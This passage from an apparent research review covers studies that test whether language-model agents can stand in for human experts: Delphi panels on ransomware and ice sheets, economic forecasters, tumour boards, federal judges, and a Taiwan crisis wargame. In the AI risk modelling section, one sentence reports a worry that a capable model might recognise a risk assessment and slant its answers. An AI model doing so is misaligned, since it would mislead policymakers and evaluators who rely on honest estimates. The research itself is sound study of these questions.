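Four of the five agents in each panel started from about $165,000. The human experts answered as if the question were about victims who pay, and started from $550,000. The agents arguably read the question more literally, but the specialists evidently understood what the study's designers wanted. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every agent's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

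In the Claude panel, feedback made the problem worse. One agent had read the question as the human experts did and estimated $575,000. The facilitator's summary gave a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The agent decided it was an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the agent in the same position kept its estimate and suggested the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

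A Delphi summary is supposed to let a well-informed minority persuade the rest through the reasons it contains. The Claude agents' written reasons never mentioned the calculation with the 30%, which appeared only in the longer reasoning the model produced before answering. The other agents didn't see that reasoning. A human panel could fail in the same way, but its members would be less likely to start with the same misunderstanding.

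### Ice sheets

For the third study, published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the specialists' median was 120 millimetres above the level expected from the trend of 2000 to 2010, while both simulated panels gave about 65 millimetres.

For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure, while Claude's was close to it. The two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6, about as much as they differed from the human specialists. All the panels were less certain about later dates and higher temperatures, as one would hope.

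The models may well have been trained on the 2019 study, but if so, they didn't just repeat its figures. Their training data probably also included later research that the specialists couldn't have seen, so newer information could explain part of the gap. Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 some measurements from after 2018, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Updating an assessment this way takes little time or effort. But nobody asked the original specialists about the new measurements, so it isn't clear whether they would have revised their estimates as much, or at all.

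### How much the personas matter

The most important result for anyone building a panel comes from the ransomware study. Lorenz and Fritz compared agents that had different personas but the same base model with agents that had the same persona but different base models:

| What changed | Average difference in round one | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| The base model | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

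Changing the base model initially affected the estimates twice as much as changing the persona, and almost nine times as much after feedback. The five simulated security experts ended up half a point apart, so the panel provides little more than a single opinion. Even the 2.4-point difference between personas may overstate their effect, because a model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt.

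In the malware study, Lorenz and Fritz also replaced all five simulated specialists with five copies of a "superforecaster", a generalist who is good at judging probabilities. This changed the estimates by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude, whereas swapping one human panel for the other changed them by 16.6. Job titles such as compliance officer and malware engineer therefore probably added little specialist knowledge to the simulated panel.

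The human experts disagreed more than the simulated panels both before and after feedback. On one relative measure, their spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55, compared with 0.49 to 0.19 for Claude's agents and 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1's. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the final spread of a simulated panel is a poor guide to how uncertain an estimate is. They recommend looking at the spread before feedback and at the gap between base models.

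The personas did affect how the agents wrote. An AI judge sorted 1,862 written reasons by the kinds of argument they contained. The human experts never cited their own role or background, while GPT-5.1's agents did so in 19% of their answers and Claude's in 10%. The agents also mentioned the panel's average about half the time, which the experts almost never did. The experts expressed real uncertainty in 66% of their answers, compared with about 95% for GPT-5.1 and 31% for Claude. GPT-5.1, whose estimates were usually closer to the experts', wrote three times as much as they did.

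### Two surveys of economic forecasters

Iadisernia and Camassa tested personas on a much larger scale, with 2,368 simulated economists. The simulated forecasts were about as accurate as those of the European Central Bank's human panel, with or without personas, but for current-year inflation they varied less than a fifth as much.

Such a narrow spread removes most of the benefit of a large panel, because averaging can cancel only the errors that differ between members. The agents' median forecast was typically off by 0.20 points, while the agents differed from each other by only 0.03, so nearly all of them made the same mistake, and adding more agents would not have corrected it.

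The way Iadisernia and Camassa chose their personas probably contributed. They began with about 370 million descriptions from PersonaHub and kept those that concerned the euro area, showed knowledge of monetary policy and expressed no opinion. The last rule excluded an economist who was "optimistic" about American growth and a technologist who was sceptical of central banks. The remaining descriptions mostly list research interests, and an interest in trade deficits, for example, gives an agent no particular reason to forecast inflation of 2.0% instead of 1.8%.

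The prompts also included the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. For January 2013, for example, each agent saw these medians, including 1.8% inflation for 2013 and 2.0% for 2017, along with the latest economic data and the central bank's most recent statement. Long-term forecasts barely change from one quarter to the next, so an agent could match the human median by copying the previous one. In the rounds up to 2023, the agents' and human forecasters' long-term inflation medians were equally accurate about 84% of the time. Iadisernia and Camassa list removing the earlier medians as a test for future work.

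Hansen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in their simulation of the American survey. They report that removing the forecasters' personal characteristics raised the average error for real GDP by 4% to 15%. Iadisernia and Camassa say this partly conflicts with their own finding.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a very small benefit from personas. In their detailed results, Hansen and colleagues describe the loss as slight and usually not statistically significant. On co-author John Horton's website, they write that removing the characteristics "modestly worsens performance". A 4% rise in a typical error of 0.5 points would be 0.02 points, and the average difference in the European study was 0.01.

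The difference, if there is one, may come from the source of the personas. Hansen and colleagues used the education, employers and job titles of the people on the real panel and, when possible, the country where they went to school. For the European personas, a model inferred who might read a given web page. An agent could learn more about how someone forecasts from their job at a bank than from a list of their interests. The studies also used different base models, GPT-4o mini for the American survey and GPT-4o for the European one, and covered different economies. Separating these explanations would require testing both kinds of persona on the same survey with the same model.

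In both studies the agents relied heavily on the information in the prompt. When Hansen and colleagues removed the personas and current economic data, errors for real GDP were 8% to 37% higher than with the full prompt. When they also removed the earlier human medians, errors were 53% to 757% higher. The simulated American panel was often more accurate than the real one, but its accuracy depended on the real panel's previous answers. A central bank that replaced its survey with agents would soon have no recent human medians to include in the prompt.

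The agents' forecasts were sometimes more spread out in the American study. In some quarters, such as the third quarter of 2008, their unemployment forecasts were distributed almost exactly like the human ones, but in others the two distributions looked quite different.

### Reproducing a medical consensus

Some panels produce recommendations instead of numbers. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce six published expert agreements on insomnia, sedentary behaviour, concussion, low back pain, shoulder pain and high blood pressure. They used the model without a panel of personas and restricted it to public sources from before each group of experts met or published.

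The paper reports that Gemini fully matched the experts on 38 of 40 statements (95%) and partly matched them on the other two, but its discussion section gives the figure as 84% of 32 statements.

Both figures have the same weakness, which is that Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data could have included the experts' conclusions. The six documents came out between 2012 and 2024, and the model came out in 2025. As in the Fed simulations, restricting the sources doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

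A second test avoided this problem by using new answers. Six sleep specialists rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the majority's on 19 of them. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping pills. Gemini endorsed the pills without reservation because they work well in the short term, while the specialists were divided and worried about the lack of long-term data. But the 20 statements came from an earlier expert consensus, so many were probably easy to agree with, and a model that agreed with everything might also have scored well.

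Gemini's explanations differed from the specialists' more than its ratings did. The specialists drew on their own experience with patients, what is practical in a clinic and how treatment should change over time. Gemini's explanations cited evidence and general principles but included none of these. Gemini could match the specialists' recommendation while leaving out much of what a doctor would need to know to apply it.

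Speed and Metwally then used the method to write new guidance on exercise, with six senior experts answering each of two questionnaires. On strength training, Gemini disagreed with the experts' consensus on four of 159 topics, including whether beginners should lift until they can't complete another repetition. Eight less experienced practitioners also answered, and only 65% of their ratings were in the same direction as the senior experts'. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest Gemini was closer to the consensus than many real practitioners are. Gemini is therefore useful for summarizing expert opinion but probably imitates an individual coach poorly. In the endurance study, Gemini also chose "neutral" or "unsure" much less often than the human experts did.

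One facilitator prepared the questions with Gemini's help, ran the model and judged how well its answers matched the specialists'. Both researchers worked for Google during the study. A second judge who didn't know which answers came from Gemini would have made the results more convincing.

### Simulated experts in AI risk models

People who model the risks of AI have a practical reason to want simulated panels. Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which estimate yearly damage as follows:

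damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes how experts estimate the change in each quantity as AI improves. They start from the hardest test task that an AI system can solve, infer what else the system could probably do, and estimate the effect on an attack.

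Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine models, so they had a human panel work on one model and used simulated experts for all nine. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a confidence level and reasons. The researchers invited 43 human experts, and nine accepted. For the simulated panel, they ran five security personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a single round, because early trials showed little benefit from a second.

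On the ransomware model, these agents came close to the human experts' probabilities but often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also expected less damage overall, and the gap grew as the AI became more capable. The model multiplies the four factors, so small errors can compound. If agents were 20% too low on each factor, their damage estimate would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the correct figure.

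Claude Opus 4.1 had given much higher counts than the human experts on the same ransomware questions. Two models from the same company therefore differed from the experts in opposite directions, although the two studies also used different prompts. A modeller with results from only one of the models could easily mistake its tendency to estimate high or low for an expert view.

The agents were also more confident than the human experts, especially about the most capable AI, where evidence is scarcest. One security expert checked all the agents' values for implausible ones. This should catch a large error but could miss a consistent tendency to underestimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

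*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these problems. Some distrusted simulated experts because so little evidence supports them. But interest in testing them was also strong, since few people understand both AI and, say, network security, and their time is expensive. Jackson and colleagues want modellers to use simulated experts within a structured process such as Delphi, with human oversight, and to check them in each area of risk. They consider comparing base models a higher priority than comparing prompts, which fits Lorenz and Fritz's findings about personas.

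Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the models estimating the risk are the same kind of technology as the systems being assessed. In Murray and colleagues' study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the experts, and its own score on Cybench helped define the best AI then available to attackers. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Even if the estimates were accurate, Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust them less than those of human experts.

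Modellers could address some of these concerns by having several specialists estimate a random sample of quantities from all nine models without seeing the agents' answers, instead of having one expert look over every value. Comparing the two sets of estimates would show whether the agents tend to estimate too low in general or only on ransomware, and by how much to correct them.

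## Do simulated specialists answer surveys and decide cases as real ones do?

A simulated panel can produce a good estimate even if its members imitate specialists poorly. Surveys and case decisions test the imitation more directly, because researchers can compare agents with specialists on each question or case. In the studies so far, agents often came close to a profession's average answer but were much worse at matching individual specialists. Facts that changed the specialists' decisions also sometimes had no effect on the agents' decisions.

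### Security staff

Giarimpampa and colleagues compared agents with the staff of security operations centres in three ways. First, six practitioners filled in a questionnaire about how their centres used AI, how much of the work was automated and what made adoption difficult. Six language models then answered as those six people. The prompts described each person's background, such as their job and industry, but included none of their answers.

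The agents' answers had little in common with the practitioners', and in most cases the overall similarity was zero. The models agreed with each other no better. The six practitioners also disagreed widely with each other, so an agent couldn't do well just by giving the consensus answer.

Some of this failure has little to do with judgement. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether a centre had used AI and how many alerts it received each day. Even someone who understood the profession well could not work out the answers from a job title and an industry. An agent with access to the centre's records might get these questions right and still misjudge what its staff find difficult.

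In the second comparison, each model imitated a published survey of 20 practitioners about false alarms by producing answers for the whole group. Ten repeated runs gave almost identical group results, so random variation can't explain the differences from the human group. The models matched the general pattern of the human answers but chose unpopular options too often.

The third comparison used surveys of security centres that the SANS Institute, a training organisation, published every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. The models estimated what percentage of practitioners chose each option in each year. Their estimates matched the real figures poorly in every year and didn't reflect the changes between years. They were no better for surveys from before the models' training ended than for later ones, so the models evidently weren't reproducing published results.

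Giarimpampa and colleagues also report that the practitioners often contradicted each other because their experience and workplaces differed, while the agents gave moderate answers in line with general good practice, whichever person they were imitating. The same models overrated unpopular options, which is compatible with giving moderate answers. A noncommittal model can choose the middle of a rating scale and also give every item on a list a sizable share.

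The study is weak evidence about current expert agents because it sampled only six people and used old models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and two small Llama models. The researchers also switched off retrieval and web search, so none of these were grounded agents. That matters most for the yearly surveys, since an agent that could read security news from 2019 and 2023 would have some basis for telling the two years apart. The prompts also had each model play the whole group, and separate agents might have differed more.

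### Physicists and philosophers

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a much larger human sample, taken from an earlier survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 (seems entirely wrong) to 100 (fully agree). The statements were about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. The main opposing view in the survey was instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for classifying and predicting what we observe.

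GPT-3.5-turbo played each of the 535 people. A physicist's prompt gave their field, their years of research, whether their work was more theoretical or experimental, and whether it was basic or applied, but no philosophical views. A philosopher's prompt included their position in the realism debate, so any agreement between the simulated and real answers is partly circular. For example, some prompts included a preference for structural realism, the view that we should trust the mathematical structure of theories but be sceptical about the objects they describe. One of the 30 statements is close to a definition of that view.

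| | Physicists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the human and agent means | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Statements with a gap under 10 points | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Largest gap | 24.6 points | 21.4 points |
| How much larger the humans' standard deviation was | 14.7 points | 12.2 points |
| How much more realist the humans were | 7.7 points | 5.6 points |
| How much more coherent the agents were | 7.7 points | 5.0 points |

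The philosophers' agents were no closer to their group's averages than the physicists' agents were to theirs, even though their descriptions included each philosopher's position. The philosophers' agents erred most on the statement about structural realism. Perhaps the model relied mostly on a general picture of each group and made little use of the individual descriptions. Running the survey with no descriptions, or with the philosophers' positions removed, would have tested this.

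An agent can also match the average rating without resembling many physicists. On some statements, the physicists' ratings were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, so an agent that answered 50 would be close to the average but far from most physicists' ratings. On most of the other statements, the physicists' ratings clustered towards one end, while the agents' ratings formed a bell curve. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match between an agent and the person it simulates can be limited.

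The agents' greater coherence may be another result of their moderate answers. The coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of a respondent's ratings on 22 realist and anti-realist statements, with the anti-realist ratings reversed. An agent that rates every statement 50 therefore gets a perfect score without taking a position on any of them, while a physicist who gives 100 to "Electrons exist" and 40 to "Physicists discover imperceptible objects" loses points.

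The agents reproduced two real differences between the professions, but both were smaller than among the humans. Human physicists were 4.3 points more realist than human philosophers, compared with a gap of 2.3 points among the agents. Human philosophers were 3.6 points more coherent than human physicists, compared with 0.9 among the agents. GPT-3.5-turbo came out before the survey's results, so it couldn't have learned these differences from them.

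### National security experts in a wargame

A wargame tests what people choose to do rather than what they believe. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams to advise the American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommended when American ships should fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, each team planned a response after the weapon accidentally caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The designers made sure no option was clearly best, so comparing the experts with simulated players measures how similar their choices are, not how accurate.

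Three OpenAI models, all now long superseded, played 80 games each. In each game, the model wrote a discussion among six players and then gave the team's choices. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions. The matches are fairly weak evidence of similarity, because a modest difference can easily go undetected in a sample of 48 human teams.

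All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. After the accident, they were also more likely than the experts to recommend increasing domestic weapons production. Other differences depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to choose to fire at Chinese vessels, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to choose cyber operations and intelligence gathering.

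The results also depended on whether the model wrote a discussion before choosing. With a discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts were. But discussion also made all three models choose more actions in total, which moved them further from the human teams. Tuning the length of the discussion to match the experts' aggressiveness would therefore have made the agents less accurate in how many actions they chose.

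The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they should. Their descriptions also had no significant effect on their choices in either move, even when Lamparth and colleagues described everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or as an "aggressive sociopath". Two such human teams would probably handle a military crisis differently.

Human teams' first moves predicted their second moves better than GPT-4o's or GPT-3.5's did. Human teams were aggressive in the second move 94% of the time after an aggressive first move and 65% of the time after a first move that calmed the situation, a difference of 29 percentage points. The difference was 26 points for GPT-4 but only about 14 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5, which both usually turned aggressive whatever they had done first.

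### Federal judges

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The case was based on a real prosecution for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Norton and Rapoport write in *Cyber-U* that the model received the same packet as the judges, which contained the facts, the lawyers' briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

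The experiment varied whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and were unaffected by sympathy. The judges in the original study responded to sympathy instead. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found that judges upheld the decision against one defendant 45 percentage points more often than against the other, while precedent had no detectable effect.

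The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's personal characteristics. This is a serious problem for building an agent from a judge's published opinions, because the written reasons here left out the factor most closely associated with the decisions. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner similarly argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without the motives and institutional pressures behind them.

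Law professors made the same mistake in Spamann and Klöhn's study, predicting that precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law schools followed precedent and ignored sympathy when they decided the case. GPT-4o therefore resembled people who had studied law but had not worked for years as judges.

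Changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o decide cases more like real judges. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary drafted by Claude and edited by the two researchers, describes several attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and also told it explicitly to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Examples of how judges had decided similar cases might have worked better, since a model could not find the judges' behaviour in the law.

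But more sympathy would not necessarily make a judge agent more faithful. With about 15 judges for each version of the defendant, the 45-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. In a later experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. An agent adjusted to match the war crimes results could imitate judges less accurately in the accident case.

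The finding that precedent has little influence has more support. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries, who also decided an international criminal appeal. In these experiments, a judge spends about an hour on an invented or adapted case, so the results don't show that judges ignore precedent in their own courts, where a higher court may overturn their decisions.

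Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, because its decisions resembled the students' and experienced judges are presumably better than students. One could reply that sympathy for a war criminal is a bias and the model was right to ignore it. Either way, it imitated the judges poorly. In his lecture, Posner also described a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made errors. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, and as with forecasting, this greater accuracy made them less like the people.

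Judges also make choices that a decision to uphold or reverse doesn't record, so an agent could match all of a judge's rulings without imitating those choices. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge and co-author of *Cyber-U*, says that if the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she would probably announce the ruling from the bench instead of writing an opinion, or add a footnote explaining that she is bound by a higher court. She also warns lawyers when a case may produce a result they'll regret, and suggests that they settle.

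### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting of surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists and other specialists who recommend treatment for individual patients. Boards record each decision, so they are convenient for testing agents. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) used the cases of 30 real patients from a German hospital who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. They gave GPT-5.4 a summary of each case and the treatment guidelines, so the system was grounded. They ran each case three times and took the majority recommendation.

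The model fully matched the German guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases (70%), and so did the board. But they weren't the same 21 cases:

| | Model matched the guidelines | Model deviated |
|---|---|---|
| Board matched the guidelines | 17 | 4 |
| Board deviated | 4 | 5 |

The model and the board gave essentially the same advice in the 17 cases where both matched the guidelines, and different advice in the eight where only one did. In the other five, both deviated from the guidelines but may or may not have given the same advice, so their direct agreement was between 57% and 73%. Krollmann and colleagues suggest that the two tended to deviate on the same difficult cases. That is plausible, but both would have matched the guidelines in about 15 cases even if their deviations had been unrelated.

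The model matched the guidelines in all ten cases of early (stage I) cancer but in only 11 of the 20 more advanced cases. Across the 90 separate runs, there were 14 major deviations from the guidelines. The model recommended too much treatment in six of these, too little in six, and gave no definite recommendation in two. A recommendation that departs from the guidelines can still be what the board wanted.

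The board probably knew things that the model didn't. The number of other illnesses a patient had was unknown for 21 of the 30, and a board can ask the treating doctor about a patient's health or wishes, details that a guideline can't supply. Agreement was higher when both sides had the same information. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* reports that, on 25 invented head and neck cases, ChatGPT-4o agreed with the board 84% of the time and Llama 3 92%. Invented cases may also be tidier and easier than real ones.

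How precisely a study defines agreement makes a large difference too. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a test on 17 real patients with two models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers:

| | Gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same aim as the board (to cure or to relieve) | 94% | 59% |
| Same first choice of treatment | 35% | 41% |

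Gemma was much better at predicting the aim but no better at choosing the treatment, so a study that asked only about the aim would have made it look like an excellent stand-in for the board. In one of the 17 cases, a model improved the board's recommendation by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done. That was useful to the patient, but it counts as a difference from the board's original decision.

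An unequal mix of cases can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, found about 60% to 70% agreement with the board's decisions. It also notes that 77 of those 107 decisions were for chemotherapy, so a program that recommended chemotherapy for everyone would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time.

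Results vary between models even for the same kind of cancer. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one model agreed substantially with the tumor board, while a more cautious one agreed less. Supplying guidelines may increase agreement. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with a board more often than MedGemma, a medical model used without retrieval. However, the guidelines may not explain the difference, because the two systems used different models.

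Giving a model the roles of different doctors seems to add little. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, a simulation using GPT-5, reports in its title that the roles affected the model's writing more than its decisions. If a simulated surgeon and a simulated radiologist agree, their agreement may therefore count as only one opinion, much like that of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated security experts.

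### Which questions agents match

Agents did best on questions that most of a profession would answer alike and on questions with few options. They could estimate physicists' average level of realism, recommend treatment for an early cancer and, with Gemma, usually identify whether a board was aiming for a cure. They did worse when the answer depended on a particular person, workplace or year, or when they had to choose one treatment from many.

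Models can also agree with people about a principle but disagree about how to act on it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had harmed their own health, for instance by drinking heavily. People rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. But most people would have given the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose to allocate it at random. Letting the models reason for longer tended to widen this gap.

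The people in that comparison were ordinary study participants, and transplant doctors might well agree with the models. The result is still a warning for studies of specialists, because a survey of attitudes would have made the models look almost perfect. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's close averages, for example, don't show whether an agent would fund the same experiments as a physicist.

An average over many cases can hide a similar failure. Suppose judges uphold 80% of convictions when the defendant is unsympathetic and 40% when the defendant is sympathetic, while an agent upholds 60% in both situations. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the judges and the agent have the same overall rate, even though how sympathetic the defendant is strongly affects the judges' decisions and has no effect on the agent's. Posner and Saran could detect this because their experiment changed one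 fact at a time.

Researchers could test tumour boards in the same way, by changing one detail of a written case, such as the patient's age, and sending the different versions to different boards. That would need more boards than most of these studies had. *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked language models against 21 sarcoma centres. A group of that size would also show how often real boards disagree with each other, and without knowing that, it is hard to interpret 70% agreement with one board.

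## Why do expert agents depart from the people they imitate?

Agents often disagree with each other too little, and they tend to give whatever answer a specialist's reputation suggests. These faults have several possible causes, which need different fixes. A longer interview with a specialist should help if the agent lacks information about that person, but not if its base model has learned to avoid strong opinions.

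Much of the evidence on why agents depart from the people they imitate comes from non-specialists, because researchers can recruit thousands of them and ask them the same question twice.

### One model behind every persona

Most simulated panels use one base model and give each member a different role description. If that model overestimates how fast prices will rise, every member will probably do the same, and averaging their forecasts won't correct the error.

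Suppose all the agents' errors are about the same size, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of N agents is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

independent equivalents = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For twenty agents and a correlation of 0.9, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.9) = 20 / 18.1, or about 1.1 independent agents. A million agents would also be equivalent to about 1.1, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ. If one agent's inflation forecast is typically off by 0.20 percentage points, averaging twenty independent agents would reduce the error to about 0.04, but averaging these twenty would reduce it only to 0.19.

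Shared errors also reduce the spread of the agents' forecasts. At a correlation of 0.9, the agents share nine-tenths of the variance and differ only in the remaining tenth. Their forecasts would have a standard deviation of about √0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06 points, so the panel would look far more certain than it should.

Correlations this high do occur. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know exactly. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for answers from one model. At those correlations, twenty agents would be equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.8 independent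 ones.

This explanation would be doubtful if giving agents different personas made their errors much less alike. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, tested this with simulated medical specialists who diagnosed 570 written cases. With one base model, the correlation between two agents' errors was 0.690 when they had the same persona and 0.648 when they had different ones. By the formula above, twenty agents would be equivalent to 1.5 independent agents with different personas and 1.4 with the same persona, a difference that could be due to chance.

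Telling an agent how to judge may matter more than assigning it a field of expertise. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an "advocate" and a "domain expert" made very similar errors when they judged whether evidence supported a statement (a correlation of 0.86). The advocate's errors were less similar to those of a "skeptic" (0.52).

A panel can also be useful when its members make similar errors. Five of Coburn and colleagues' simulated specialists discussed each case and together listed 61% of the diagnoses that doctors had given. One agent listed 53%, and combining 35 separate attempts by the same model raised that only to 54%. One agent's unusual suggestion can improve a list, even though it would barely change an average. But the discussion may have helped more than the different specialties did. Testing five copies of one specialist, with the same kind of discussion, would show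 how much the specialties contributed.

Real specialists share errors too, because some shocks surprise everyone. A high correlation between agents' errors therefore has to be compared with the correlation between specialists' errors on the same questions.

### Filling gaps with the typical person

No description of a person covers every question, so an agent has to guess some answers. The safest guess is what similar people usually say. This keeps the average error low, but it makes the agent answer like a typical member of the group rather than like the individual.

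In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured how much a very detailed description of a person helps an agent imitate them. They built agents of American adults from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The agents and the people then answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

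| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the agent's and the person's answers, as a share of the answer scale. Random answers scored 0.629. Giving agents the full record instead of 14 facts improved the correlation, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record agents' answers differed from the demographic agents' by 0.13 and from the actual people's by 0.25.

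Perhaps people's answers vary so much from day to day that no agent could predict them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's particular response to this question + noise

Anna Holm, the invented central banker, has a general tendency to favour higher rates than her colleagues do. Her habit of voting to hold when unemployment has risen for three months is a particular response.

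Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, roughly four weeks apart, to separate stable views from noise. Leaving aside the average answer to each question, noise accounted for 39% of the variation, general tendencies for 6% and particular responses for 55%. The agents recovered only about a tenth of the particular responses, even though these made up most of what was predictable about a person.

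In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average of other people's answers to a question predicted a person's answer better than that person's agent did. The agents did use the personal records, though. When the researchers swapped agents between people in Peng and colleagues' studies, the share of personal variation that the agents explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

This also explains why a narrow spread isn't always a mistake. If a record explains 4.4% of the variation between people, the most accurate guesses from it will vary only about a fifth as much as the real answers (√0.044 = 0.21). The agents' answers to a typical question varied 63% as much. The agents differed from each other about three times as much as the most accurate guesses would, but still less than people do. Making the agents more varied would bring their spread closer to the human one without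 making any of them a better imitation.

Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the records lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. A simple statistical method explained 9.0% of the personal variation from the same records, about twice as much as the agent, so the records contained some of the information. But the method had also learned from other people's answers to each question, which the agent had not.

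The agents did much better when the record was relevant. On ten questions about the person's support for various policies, they recovered about 25% of the particular responses, compared with less than 1% on 29 other questions. This is encouraging for expert agents because they usually answer questions on subjects their specialists have written about.

### Knowing too much

Giving a model the role of someone less informed doesn't remove any of the model's knowledge. The agent has to work out what the person wouldn't know, then keep that knowledge from affecting the answer.

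Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had six models take a Norwegian reading test as a pupil aged ten or eleven, and told them in the prompt that the pupil might make mistakes. Real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models answered 96% or more. Stronger models from the same company scored higher, which made them worse imitations. Random guessing got 38% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's. The texts contained the answers, so the models scored too high because they read too well, not because they knew too much.

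In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast some events that happened before their training ended and some that happened after. The models did much better on the earlier events. Telling them to use only what people knew before January 2023 removed just 48% of that advantage.

To check whether the later events were harder to predict, Li, Wang and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. On events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

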